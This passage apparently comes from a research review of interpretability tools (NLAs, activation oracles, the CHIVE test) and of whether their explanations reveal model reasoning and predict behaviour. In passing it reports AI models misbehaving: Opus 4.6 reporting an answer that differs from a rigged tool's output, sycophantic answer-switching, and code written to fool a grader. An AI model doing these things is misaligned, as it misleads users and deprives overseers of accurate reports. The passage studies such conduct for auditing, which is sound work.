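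Lindsey and colleagues found that a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route, so the experiment shows that the Texas step can determine the answer but not that it normally does so alone. Šekrst and Geld add that the manipulated features belong to the substitute model. They accept that the test is still partly independent of the substitute, because Haiku itself produced the answer "Sacramento", and a substitute that misrepresented Haiku would tend to predict effects that then failed to appear. The method is also hard to apply widely, since Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

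### Reading a computation from a row of dots

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gathered evidence for all three strengths without using a verbalizer. They gave the open models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" and put meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. The filler improved accuracy, for example raising DeepSeek V3's from 31% to 61% on systems of equations.

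The *logit lens* applies a model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer and shows which tokens that activation favours. In the addition task, it showed the first atomic number most strongly at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 got the answer wrong, both atomic numbers still appeared but the sum did not. An explanation that listed the two numbers would therefore be correct whether or not the model got the answer right, but a reader who concluded from it that the model had added them would sometimes be wrong.

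One experiment tested whether the model used what it had stored at the dots to answer questions that add a given number to a fact, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93. It paired questions that had the same added number but different facts, and copied what the model had stored at the dots for the first question into its run on the second. With 100 dots, this moved the first question's answer from about 96th to about 11th place among the model's candidates for the next token, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The contents of the dots therefore contributed to the answer, but replacing them was usually not enough to make the model give the first question's answer.

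The logit lens is less useful in early layers, where vectors are not yet in the form that the output step expects. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the *Jacobian lens* to correct for this. For each layer $\ell$, it averages the effect of a small change in the activation on the final-layer vectors at the same and later positions:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

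Here $t$ is the position of the activation and $t'$ is the position of the final vector. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the output step gives a ranked list of words that the activation disposes the model to output, now or later. Researchers can also swap the activation's components for two of these words, such as "Texas" and "California", leaving the rest of the vector unchanged. An auditor could use the list to check whether a concept from an explanation is present, and the swap to check whether the model uses it. The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, so an auditor could use it to check for "Texas" but not directly for a whole formula.

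### Why the prediction should name an answer

Researchers often test whether a model uses its written reasoning by editing a step and checking whether the answer changes to match. Bhupatiraju (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared this with a test on the activations. The models worked through chains of two to six lookups and wrote down each intermediate result. At the tokens where a model stated a result, Bhupatiraju replaced the model's activations with activations from a run with a different result. The replacement implied a particular final answer, so the test could distinguish a model that used the new value from one that the intervention had only disrupted.

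On the same items, the ordinary text-editing test gave 88.2%, 11.4 percentage points higher than the activation test. The gap was up to 20 points on the easiest items. For the small model Qwen3-1.7B, the activation test gave 54.8% overall, falling from 68% with two lookups to 30% with six. So a model can write down a correct step and often not depend on its own representation of it. The same could be true of a step that a verbalizer reads correctly from an activation.

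### Competition problems without written working

Hu and Greenblatt tested whether NLAs can report this kind of silent reasoning. They used about 900 competition problems, roughly two-thirds from US middle-school contests and the rest from Hungarian high-school contests. They tested Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, which all have publicly released NLAs. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and the problem repeated five times, and the model had to answer immediately. The NLA then explained one activation, taken at the last token before the answer, about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers.

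Five runs of Claude Opus 4.7 graded each explanation, and the researchers took the median. There were seven headings:

- **Output:** does the explanation predict the model's answer?
- **Answer:** does it predict the correct answer?
- **Problem:** does it reproduce the problem?
- **Method:** does it indicate how the model tried to solve it?
- **Values:** does it give the intermediate values?
- **Coherence:** does it contain reasoning that leads to the model's answer?
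- **Mistake:** does it identify an error that explains a wrong answer?

The grades distinguish explanations that single out the right item from those that only mention it, often among several competing items. Qwen's explanations were of little use. The table gives the results for the other two models on the 123 easiest problems. Each model solved 45 of them.

| Content of the explanation | Gemma, correct | Gemma, wrong | Llama, correct | Llama, wrong |
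|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the model's answer | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| Singles out the model's answer | 42% | 0% (0 of 78) | 44% | 10% |
| Hints at reasoning that could lead to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Resembles a chain of reasoning | 16% | 1% (1 of 78) | 16% | 0% (0 of 78) |

The 42% (confidence interval 28% to 58%) and the 16% (7% to 30%) come from only 45 problems. The graders agreed almost perfectly on whether an explanation predicted the answer, but much less on intermediate values and mistakes, so the figures about reasoning are more tentative.

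One of the best explanations concerned the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). It gave the slope formula, the fraction 14/7 and the answer 2, although it also suggested 1.5. More often, the reader has to infer much of the calculation. Another problem asks for the largest of three two-digit primes that add up to 53, where two of them end in 3 and the other in 7. The primes are 13, 17 and 23. The explanation mentioned 17 and 13. A reader who took this literally would conclude that Gemma had found the two smaller primes, but that calculation leads to 23, and Gemma answered 43. That answer would fit 3, 7 and 43, which add up to 53 but are not all two-digit numbers.

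Some of the low scores may reflect the models rather than the NLAs. Hu and Greenblatt trained a probe to predict the first token of Gemma's answer. The probe was right about 80% of the time at the last layer, but at the layer the NLA reads it did no better than always guessing "1". They had little data for this test, but the result suggests that Gemma may not yet have selected an answer at that layer, in which case an accurate explanation couldn't have singled one out.

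### Reasoning invented from the problem

The explanations did better when the model was right. One would also expect this if the verbalizer recovered the problem and the answer and made up the working, because plausible steps are easier to invent for a correct answer than for a wrong one. Wrong answers were also harder to predict, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. Across the full set of problems, 27% of the Gemma explanations that predicted a correct answer contained reasonably coherent reasoning, compared with one of the 26 that predicted a wrong answer.

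Hu and Greenblatt checked whether the reconstruction score gave evidence against invention. They took a problem about how many 24-cent cans of soup someone can buy for a dollar, created variants by changing the price, and measured how well each NLA reconstructed the differences between them. Their measure, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), is essentially 1 minus the FVE, calculated over these variants alone. An FVU above 1 means that the NLA does worse than giving the variants' average direction every time, and all three NLAs scored above 1. Gemma's NLA still registered the price change to some extent, but Qwen's seemed not to.

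A good FVE on ordinary text doesn't show that an NLA can distinguish one set of intermediate values from another. The NLA can still fail this test because activations from unrelated texts differ far more than activations from variants of one problem. Suppose an NLA has an FVE of 0.7, so its error is 30% of the variance across all texts. The variance among the soup variants might be only 10% of that total, even though the price determines every number in the calculation. If the error is the same on these variants, it is three times the variance among them, which is an FVU of 3.

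The researchers then showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 ten examples of real explanations and had it invent new ones from the problem statements alone. A single invented explanation usually gave a worse reconstruction than the real one, but the best of ten was as good. The NLAs' reconstruction scores are therefore no higher than invention could achieve, though this doesn't prove that the NLAs invent their reasoning.

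An activation oracle for Qwen3-8B wrote much more polished reasoning, but this was not reassuring. When it received activations from the text of the problem, it produced convincing solutions about as often when Qwen got the answer badly wrong. In another set-up, without those activations, Qwen correctly found that there are 105 ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The oracle described dividing eight people into four couples and gave the formula

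$$\frac{8!}{2^4 \times 4!} = 105$$

The formula is right. The oracle may have read the structure of the calculation from Qwen's activations, or it may have recovered a rough idea of the problem and solved it itself.

Even a successful intervention can mislead. One problem asks for the smallest positive integer $n$ such that $2^n + 1$ and $2^n - 1$ are both composite. The answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. The NLA's explanation mentioned Carmichael numbers, a special kind of composite number, the smallest of which is 561. When Hu and Greenblatt edited the explanation to refer to powers of two with composite neighbours and steered Gemma with the difference, the model answered 6.

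This result does not confirm the diagnosis of the error, because steering vectors made in the same way for other problems also corrected this answer 17% of the time. Of 65 candidate problems, Gemma got 11 right when steered with the problem's own vector and 10 right when steered with a randomly chosen problem's vector. For most of these problems, the content of the edit seems to have mattered little. Gemma may already have been so close to the right answer that almost any disturbance could produce it. Claude Opus 4.7 also guessed the Carmichael mistake easily from the problem and the wrong answer, without seeing the explanation.

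### Changing the rhyme

The couplet about the carrot provides better evidence because the intervention aimed at an unusual result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation of Opus 4.6's activation at the line break, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". As in the reward experiment, they steered with the difference $\Delta$ between the two reconstructions, adding it to the activation $h$ at that one token:

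$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

The factor $\alpha$ sets the length of the added vector relative to the activation. When $\alpha$ was 0.5 or higher, no completion ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One new line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

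A general disturbance might have removed "rabbit", but it is unlikely to have produced "mouse" and "house" so often. This result is therefore stronger than the one for the Carmichael problem. Still, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, the vector may have simply made the model more likely to say "mouse", a word in the edited explanation, without changing a plan.

Earlier experiments on Haiku 3.5 make a plan more plausible. Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the same line break, and steering with such features had an effect only there. If steering had merely promoted a word, it should also have worked at later tokens. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words leading up to the rhyme to suit "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting a different planned word made Haiku end the line with that word 70% of the time. But the researchers found features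 for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan, or their tools may miss some plans.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also replaced the activation at the line break outright with the vector rebuilt from the "mouse" explanation, but Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. If the rhyme had depended entirely on that activation, the replacement should have had some effect. At later tokens, the model can also read the line break's activations from earlier layers, and it can work out a rhyme again from "grab it". The researchers suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer or be spread across several tokens, or that the reconstruction may be too inaccurate.

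In Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse", using an NLA trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning. This is good evidence that Haiku's rhyme depends on the activation the NLA describes. The steering in Opus 4.6 shows only that a strong intervention at that point can change the rhyme.

Šekrst and Geld propose a routine check of this kind for any statement about what a state does. If editing the statement does not move the reconstruction, it remains unverified. If the reconstruction does move, researchers steer with the difference and see whether the model behaves as the statement predicts. The maths results suggest some additions:

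1. Write down the expected new output before steering, and choose one that the model would rarely produce by accident.
2. Change only the statement under test.
3. Make a second edit with a different expected output. For the couplet, this could be another animal with its own rhyme.
4. Steer with vectors of the same length from unrelated explanations, and at other tokens.
5. Replace the activation as well as adding to it, since a strong push can create an effect that the original activation did not have.

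### The answer that the tool did not change

In the test with the rigged tool, Opus 4.6 reported 491 although the tool had returned 492. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and gone back to that answer instead of using the tool's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph and found features for "ends with 91" active across the original problem, before the tool call. When the model wrote its answer, it drew on the tool's output, but more strongly on this earlier result.

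The graph is independent evidence that the model had computed at least the last two digits early. An explanation invented after the fact from the final answer would not have predicted features at those earlier tokens. The evidence that the model used this early calculation in its answer is weaker, because the graph estimates each feature's influence from gradients, the calculated effects of very small changes. Suppressing the "ends with 91" features would test that use directly. If the model then reported 492, its answer had depended on the early calculation. If it still wrote 491, it could have worked the sum out again. Neither result would show whether the model meant to hide the discrepancy.

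### What a single activation leaves out

A basic NLA describes one vector, but an algorithm's steps are spread over layers and positions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLAs currently can't show how representations combine across layers or which algorithms a model implements.

Haiku 3.5's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 did not match the computation that Lindsey and colleagues found. The model used two parallel paths. One estimated that the sum was near 92, the other used a memorised table to work out that 6 plus 9 ends in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

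An activation near the end of this process might contain "near 92", "ends in 5" and "95". A verbalizer could report all three correctly without revealing that the first two came from separate paths. It could also say that the model carried the 1, because the verbalizer usually starts as a copy of the target model and has presumably learned the same textbook description of addition. That claim would be consistent with the final answer of 95.

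Running the NLA at several layers can help establish the order of steps, as it did for the octagon. But the NLAs for Gemma and Llama work only moderately well even a few layers away from the layer they were trained on. If a step first appears at a distant layer, the NLA may miss it or describe it badly, which would make the step seem to happen later than it did.

### Reading many layers at once

Bazzani and Mossing trained a multilayer NLA for Qwen3-8B that receives 28 vectors from the same token, one for each of layers 8 to 35. Its reconstructor still rebuilds only layer 24. Bazzani and Mossing tested the NLA on 4,913 competition problems from MATH and had Qwen answer with just a number. A judge then looked for a plausible technique in the explanations, such as "using Vieta's formula". The NLA had five attempts at each problem, and the problem counted as a success if at least one attempt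 succeeded.

The multilayer NLA did about as well as the ordinary one or better on this test and most of the others. Its clearest gains were in naming concepts that the researchers had injected at layer 12, and secret words that the ordinary NLA reads more easily from early layers. If Qwen's silent reasoning on MATH problems were mostly visible at other layers and the NLA were good at reporting it, we might have expected a similarly clear gain on those problems.

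Even a large gain on MATH might not mean that the verbalizer had become better at identifying the techniques Qwen used. The judge sees the problem, Qwen's answer and the correct answer, and decides whether a technique is plausible, not whether Qwen used it. A verbalizer that recovered the problem more accurately from 28 layers could therefore score higher by guessing techniques that suit the problem.

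Longer training didn't help either. Averaged over the ordinary NLA and three versions with wider input, the MATH score rose sharply in the first 100 iterations of reinforcement learning and then declined, while reconstruction continued to improve. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that information about the reasoning may contribute too little to reconstructing layer 24, so the verbalizer gradually replaces it with information that contributes more. This is plausible given Anthropic's report that the patterns revealed by the Jacobian lens affect performance on multi-step tasks despite being smaller in magnitude than other representations. Reconstruction error depends on the size of what is missing, not on its importance to the answer, so an NLA may be able to omit such a pattern with little increase in error.

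Bazzani and Mossing also tried reconstructing layers 8, 12, 16 and 20 as well as layer 24, which should have rewarded information from earlier in the computation, but they found no clear benefit. A multilayer NLA reads every layer from 8 to 35, but it combines them in a single text without labeling which layer each phrase came from. If the text mentioned both the diagonal formula and the number 20, a reader couldn't tell which the model had reached first.

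## Testing claims about what the model will do or would have done

Claims about the target model's output are easier to check than claims about its internal steps, because anyone who can run the model can see what it writes. These claims are either *forecasts* of the output that follows the activation, such as "the next line will end in 'rabbit'", or *counterfactuals* about what the model would have written in other circumstances, such as "without the hint, it would have answered B".

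We check a forecast by letting the model continue, and a counterfactual by changing the prompt and running the model again. Sampling is partly random, so both checks need many runs and produce a rate. If the model answers B in 3 of 30 responses with the hint and in 24 of 30 without it, the results strongly support the claim that removing the hint makes B more likely.

This ground truth is available only while someone can run the same version of the model and make the edit cleanly. Deleting a hint is easy, but it may be impossible to make a staged emergency indistinguishable from a real one.

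### Counterfactual simulatability

A good explanation of one answer should help a reader predict the model's other answers. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls this property *counterfactual simulatability*. Suppose a model says that eagles can fly and gives the reason that all birds can fly. A reader would infer that the model will also say that penguins can fly. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

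They measure this with two quantities. Let $C^*$ be the set of related inputs for which the explanation $e$ implies an answer, $h_e(x')$ the answer the reader infers for input $x'$, and $o_{x'}$ the model's actual answer. *Precision* is the share of correct inferences:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\left[h_e(x') = o_{x'}\right]$$

*Generality* is one minus the average similarity between the inputs in $C^*$, so an explanation that covers a wide range of questions scores higher.

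GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explained their own answers with a precision of about 80% on yes/no questions, and precision was unrelated to how plausible people found the explanations. For example, GPT-4 said it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork, but then said pork belly is not hard to find there.

A precision of 80% is hard to judge without knowing how well readers would have guessed with no explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) address this by having the predictor guess the model's answer once without the explanation and once with it, and counting only the improvement in the explanation's favour. For a verbalizer, the guess without the explanation is the transcript-only baseline.

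### Writing the prediction before the run

An auditor can test a behaviour claim from an explanation as follows:

1. Turn the behaviour into a yes/no question that a judge can answer from a single response, and don't change the wording afterwards.
2. Specify one edit to the prompt and the smallest change in the behaviour's rate that would count.
3. Have one predictor read the transcript and write down the probability that the edit causes such a change. Have a second predictor do the same with the transcript and the explanation.
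4. Sample the target model about 30 times on each version of the prompt and measure both rates.
5. Repeat this for many claims, including plausible ones that turn out to be false, and compare the two predictors' scores.

The third step has to come before the fourth because explanations are vague enough to fit almost any result in hindsight. The test also needs enough responses to each prompt. The standard error of the difference between two rates can be as high as 13 percentage points with 30 responses per prompt and 22 with 10, so a change of 10 points would be very weak evidence of a real difference.

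One way to score the predictors is the *Brier score*, the average squared distance between the stated probabilities and what happened. If $p_i$ is the probability given to claim $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false, then

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and a predictor who always says 50% scores 0.25. The numbers in this example are invented for illustration.

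| Claim: this edit changes the answer | Outcome | Transcript only | Squared error | With explanation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hint | True | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Reorder the options | False | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Delete the system prompt | True | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.64 |
| Shorten the question | False | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.165** | | **0.195** |

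The explanation improved three of the four predictions, but the overall score got worse because the fourth was confidently wrong. An auditor who remembered only the hint would think the explanation had helped.

Many of the studies below instead report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so a predictor who gave 51% to every true claim and 49% to every false one would have a perfect AUROC but a Brier score of 0.24.

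### Forecasting the next answer

Verbalizers can predict what a model will do more easily than what it would have done, since the model may already be preparing its output at the position the verbalizer reads. Results still vary a lot.

Sood, in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, trained a simple classifier on the words of NLA explanations of the last prompt token in two open models. On survey questions, the classifier predicted which answer the model was about to choose with an AUROC of at least 0.98. The explanations therefore contain this information, but a person might not be able to find it, because the classifier learned from labelled examples which words go with which answer, and those words need not look like a prediction.

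The researchers who tested the released Qwen3 oracles on the swimming-pool puzzles had much less success with direct questions. They asked the oracle which of two answers Qwen3-32B was about to give to a moral dilemma, using activations from the tokens just before the response. The AUROC was 0.55. When Qwen had to solve arithmetic problems without written working, the oracle kept giving 10 and 12 as answers, even when the correct answer was 138 or −8369.

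The correct number may have ranked high among the oracle's candidates, but they did not check this. They also read the activations halfway through the model, where Qwen may not have computed an answer yet. NLAs have done somewhat better on competition maths, as the octagon example suggests, but they often fail to identify the specific answer the model is about to give.

### The CHIVE test

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues published the largest test of counterfactual claims so far. Their pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), searches a model's responses to real user prompts for odd behaviour, then runs experiments to find the cause.

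In one investigation, Gemma 3 27B explained a script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`, which multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma treated `max` as the upper limit and gave the range as 2 to 9.

CHIVE first samples 30 responses to each prompt, and in this case 26 contained the error. A screening model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, flags the behaviour as unexpected and writes the yes/no question for measuring it. An investigator agent then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, sampling 30 new responses for each. Renaming the parameters `a` and `b` reduced the error to 1 response in 30. When they were named `upper` and `lower`, the error still appeared in about 57% of responses. Removing the rest of the script made almost no difference. Finally, a judge checks whether the experiments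 support the investigator's account.

Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured outcomes as the answer key, because that account may be incomplete or partly wrong. A claim that an edit changes the behaviour counts as true if the rate moved by at least 50 points and false if it moved by at most 15. They discard claims that fall in between. The false claims are plausible, since each began as a hypothesis the investigator thought worth testing. After filtering out vague causes, edits that changed several things and results that did not replicate, they had 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B.

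A predictor agent then read the transcript and one claim and gave the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also call a tool up to five times. With the activation oracle, the predictor chose a passage and a question. With the NLA or the sparse autoencoder, it chose up to 32 tokens per call. The NLA returned explanations, and the sparse autoencoder returned the 15 most active features at each token, with their descriptions. The table shows the AUROC for the claims about Gemma.

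| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any predictor's score, and two of them considerably lowered Gemini's. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, with and without visible reasoning, and for the unfiltered set of 4,433 claims about Gemma. Allowing more calls or more tokens didn't help, and neither did giving the predictor the explanation of every token in short transcripts. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 work overnight to optimize the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

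### What the explanations told the predictor

The predictors made some use of the tools. In one case, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The claim was that adding an explicit requirement for natural-language replies would change the recommendation. The NLA's explanations contained nothing about the difference between models that generate text and models that don't, so the predictor reasoned that there was nothing for the added requirement to influence. It lowered its probability that the claim was true from 50% to 25%, and the claim was false.

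In another case, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, and Gemma called a tool with the channel name "xqc", which it had copied from a default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's explanations mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor lowered its probability that the default mattered from 56% to 32%. But changing the default eliminated the behaviour.

Over the whole test, these gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The main reason seems to be that the explanations mention both the prompt feature and the behaviour but almost never connect them. Reading every token of the transcript, instead of just those the predictor chose, raised the share of edits with a stated connection only from 0.6% to 1.2%.

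Weaker clues were more common. A judge who did not know the outcomes found at least one supporting clue for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. Such a finding alone would raise the probability that a claim is true from 50% to about 61%. But most of the clues repeated what the transcript already showed, and adding them to predictions made from the transcript alone changed the AUROC by 0.001.

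The tools also made the predictor more sceptical. When the NLA changed the predictor's verdict, it moved it towards "no effect" more than 80% of the time. This lowered accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false claims from 74% to 81%. The predictor may have been treating the absence of a causal statement as evidence that there was no cause, which would be a mistake with a tool that leaves out causal statements nearly every time.

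### How far the result applies to audits

In their summary, Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why the tools might be more useful in a real audit than in the test. Most of the behaviours tested were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. Auditors are more interested in behaviour like writing code to fool a grader, which the model may represent more distinctly. Auditors can also concentrate on the few explanations that are unusually specific, while the test averages over all of them. Many audit claims are about what the model believed, and detecting a belief can be valuable even if nobody knows what it caused.

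We don't know whether these differences favour the tools. Karvonen and colleagues think that failing on simple, checkable causes is a discouraging sign for harder ones, and they regard causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive. They also point out that most case studies in system cards don't compare the tools with a reader given only the transcript, so the apparent successes may not have depended on activations.

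One of them makes a stronger case for the tools in a commentary on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum version. CHIVE only includes behaviours that someone can explain by editing the prompt, which favours methods that work from inputs and outputs. Activations should be most useful where such edits fail. For example, it would be very hard to write a convincing scenario in which a model has the chance to kill someone, so researchers can't easily compare its behaviour in tests and in real use. The commentary still describes CHIVE as a fair test on which the tools could have helped, and treats the result as a reason to be less confident in them.

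Another common defence is that verbalizers are for suggesting hypotheses, which auditors then check by other means. Karvonen and colleagues took four cases from the NLA paper, including the Russian replies and the ignored tool result, and described each behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, whose training data predates the paper. They asked for five possible causes. The NLA's suggested cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts for every case and both models. An NLA could still help auditors scan thousands of transcripts for odd behaviour. But when the behaviour is already known, a frontier model can usually supply the hypothesis, and the harder task is working out which one is right.

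Verbalizers do well on the guessing-game models, where an auditor can look for a concept that has no place in the prompt. But in ordinary behaviour the cause is usually something in the prompt, such as a parameter name, and it doesn't stand out from everything else the model has read.

### Whether a hint changed the answer

A planted hint narrows the counterfactual question to one candidate cause. For the black-square test described earlier, Bazzani and Mossing sampled Qwen3-8B's answer to the last question five times with the misleading square and five times without it. They counted the hint as influential if the model chose the marked option with the square but answered correctly without it, and as not influential if the model gave the same wrong answer with and without the square. This gave them 438 cases of each type, matched for difficulty.

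A judge then read the NLA's explanation of the activation at the last square, along with 48 labelled examples, and estimated the probability that the hint had influenced the answer. Scores improved only during the first 100 iterations of reinforcement learning, and none of the changes to the NLA raised them. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about counterfactuals, and that the explanations already convey that information.

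Where the activation was read may also have limited the result. At the square, the model hasn't yet processed any later options, so it may not have chosen an answer that the activation could contain.

Sood instead read the last token of the prompt, by which point the model had processed the whole prompt. He asked each question with and without pressure towards one option, such as a claim that most people had chosen it. A trial counted as *swayed* if the pressure changed the model's answer to the favoured option. For the survey questions, the words of the explanations predicted the direction of the pressure with an AUROC of 0.81 or more, where he could measure it. They predicted whether the model was swayed with an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.60, and the model's answer alone predicted this about as well.

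A linear probe on the same activations scored 0.86 on the claim about what most people chose, while the explanations scored 0.58. The gap was much smaller for a persona who states a preference, where the probe scored 0.68 and the explanations 0.60. Sood concludes that the activations contained information that the explanations left out.

That information may not be counterfactual, though. Under Sood's definition, a trial counts as swayed only if the model's answer matches the one the pressure favours. A probe that detected only this match would therefore score above chance without any information about what the model would otherwise have said. A classifier that counts words would struggle to detect the match even if the explanation named both options, because it weighs each word or word pair separately. A fairer comparison would include only trials in which the model gave the favoured answer,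 including some in which it would have given that answer without the pressure.

Sood also added a sentence to each explanation stating whether the pressure had moved the model. A true sentence helped the reconstructor no more than a false one, which suggests that NLA training doesn't reward the verbalizer for reporting influence. In another control, Sood added a telltale word to every explanation from a swayed trial and asked a language model to pick the swayed trial from each pair. It was right 43% of the time for one NLA and 71% for the other, where guessing gives 50%, so a judge can miss a signal that is present. Bazzani and Mossing's judge had labelled examples to learn from, but its errors could still account for some of the missing signal in their results.

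The Qwen3 oracles had similar difficulty with *sycophancy*, or changing an answer to suit the user. The researchers chose moral dilemmas on which Qwen3-32B reliably switched from A to B when the user expressed a preference, and asked the oracle whether the user had influenced the answer. Given the model's whole response, the oracle separated 10 influenced cases from 10 others with an AUROC of 0.60. With so few cases, the standard error is about 0.13, so the result is compatible with guessing. A probe reached 0.77, but on its own training examples. Bauer and colleagues reported a score of 0.83 for an oracle on sycophancy, as mentioned earlier, which suggests that the scoring method matters here too.

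### Training on the outcomes

CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed Qwen3-8B its own transcripts, each with a proposed edit, and trained it to predict, with a "Yes" or "No", whether the edit would change its behaviour. They used about 37,000 examples for Qwen3-8B, then did the same with the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, using about 40,000.

The skill carried over to settings that were not in the training data. In one, users gave their own opinion on a moral dilemma, and the model had to say whether its verdict would change without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B said "Yes" every time. Afterwards, it said "Yes" in 82% of the cases where the verdict did change and 9% of those where it didn't. Opus 4.8, reading the same transcripts, said "Yes" in 67% and 12% of these cases, respectively. The verdict agreed with the user in every test case, so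 the model could not succeed just by noticing the agreement.

On new CHIVE claims, both trained models came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's AUROC. Without the filters, they did slightly better than Opus, mainly on behaviours with vague causes. So a predictor could score slightly higher than the transcript-only results in the tool test.

Training the models to write out the causes of their behaviour worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors, but they were specific, confident and often wrong, so they misled strong ones.

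A trained "Yes" or "No" is a claim about behaviour with a known error rate, which most sentences in an NLA explanation lack. It is doubtful whether the answer also explains the model's activations. The model computes its own activations as it rereads the transcript and could draw on them, but the training rewards only correct predictions, so the model could simply have learned what Qwen models tend to do.

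Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to predict Qwen3-8B, using the same data Qwen had been trained on to predict itself, and trained Qwen on data about Llama. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Qwen's answers about itself therefore don't seem to depend on information found only in Qwen's activations, and presenting them as readings of those activations would be misleading.

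Other experiments suggest the opposite. In the hint experiment by Li and colleagues described earlier, Qwen3-8B was much better than Llama at predicting its own changes of answer. Karvonen and colleagues can't explain the difference. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that both models are still learning general tendencies when behaviour is more varied, so an advantage from self-access would appear only with more data.

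*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports a larger advantage. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a separate "observer" role for answering questions about what the model did or will do. They first trained it on ordinary predictions and on explaining responses shaped by a hidden instruction. They then used reinforcement learning, partly on CHIVE-style edits with a reward based on the Brier score. On tests for behaviour such as sycophancy and cheating on code, the observer's mean AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.828 for an external model reading the transcript and 0.796 for an activation oracle.

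The counterfactual training probably contributed little to that figure, since the first stage alone reached 0.904 in a comparison of data mixtures. Reinforcement learning helped mainly when the observer reasoned before answering, raising its score from 0.719 to 0.823.

Two larger models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which the researchers take as evidence that sharing weights with the target helps. But both did much worse than the external reader, which had no such training. The training may have suited those models badly, in which case the gap is weak evidence about access to internals. The researchers leave open whether the observer reports internal states or has learned to model the assistant from outside.

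### Do activations contain counterfactuals?

An activation comes from a single run on a single prompt. The model's behavior on another prompt depends on its weights and on the activations that prompt would produce. When Gemma processes `max` and `min`, it need not represent what it would have output for `a` and `b`. If it doesn't, no verbalizer can read the answer from that activation, however well trained.

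Activations may contain more evidence about some counterfactuals than others. A model given the user's opinion might represent both that opinion and the answer it would otherwise have given, and the conflict between them would be informative.

Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*. They gave two open models moral dilemmas, with or without a suggestion that the author was in the wrong. The models rarely acknowledged the suggestion, and Gemma 4 E4B did so in as few as 4 of 500 responses. They kept each response fixed and compared the model's next-token probabilities under the two prompts. They then trained a small network to edit the activations under one prompt so that the probabilities would match those under the other.

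For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the edits closed 47.8% of the gap. The network received only the current run's activations, so it could approximate much of the counterfactual from these and what it had learned about the suggestion. But it had learned a single, known edit from many pairs of prompts, and the rest of the target model still had to run to produce the result. A verbalizer would have to approximate the counterfactual for any edit and put the answer into words.

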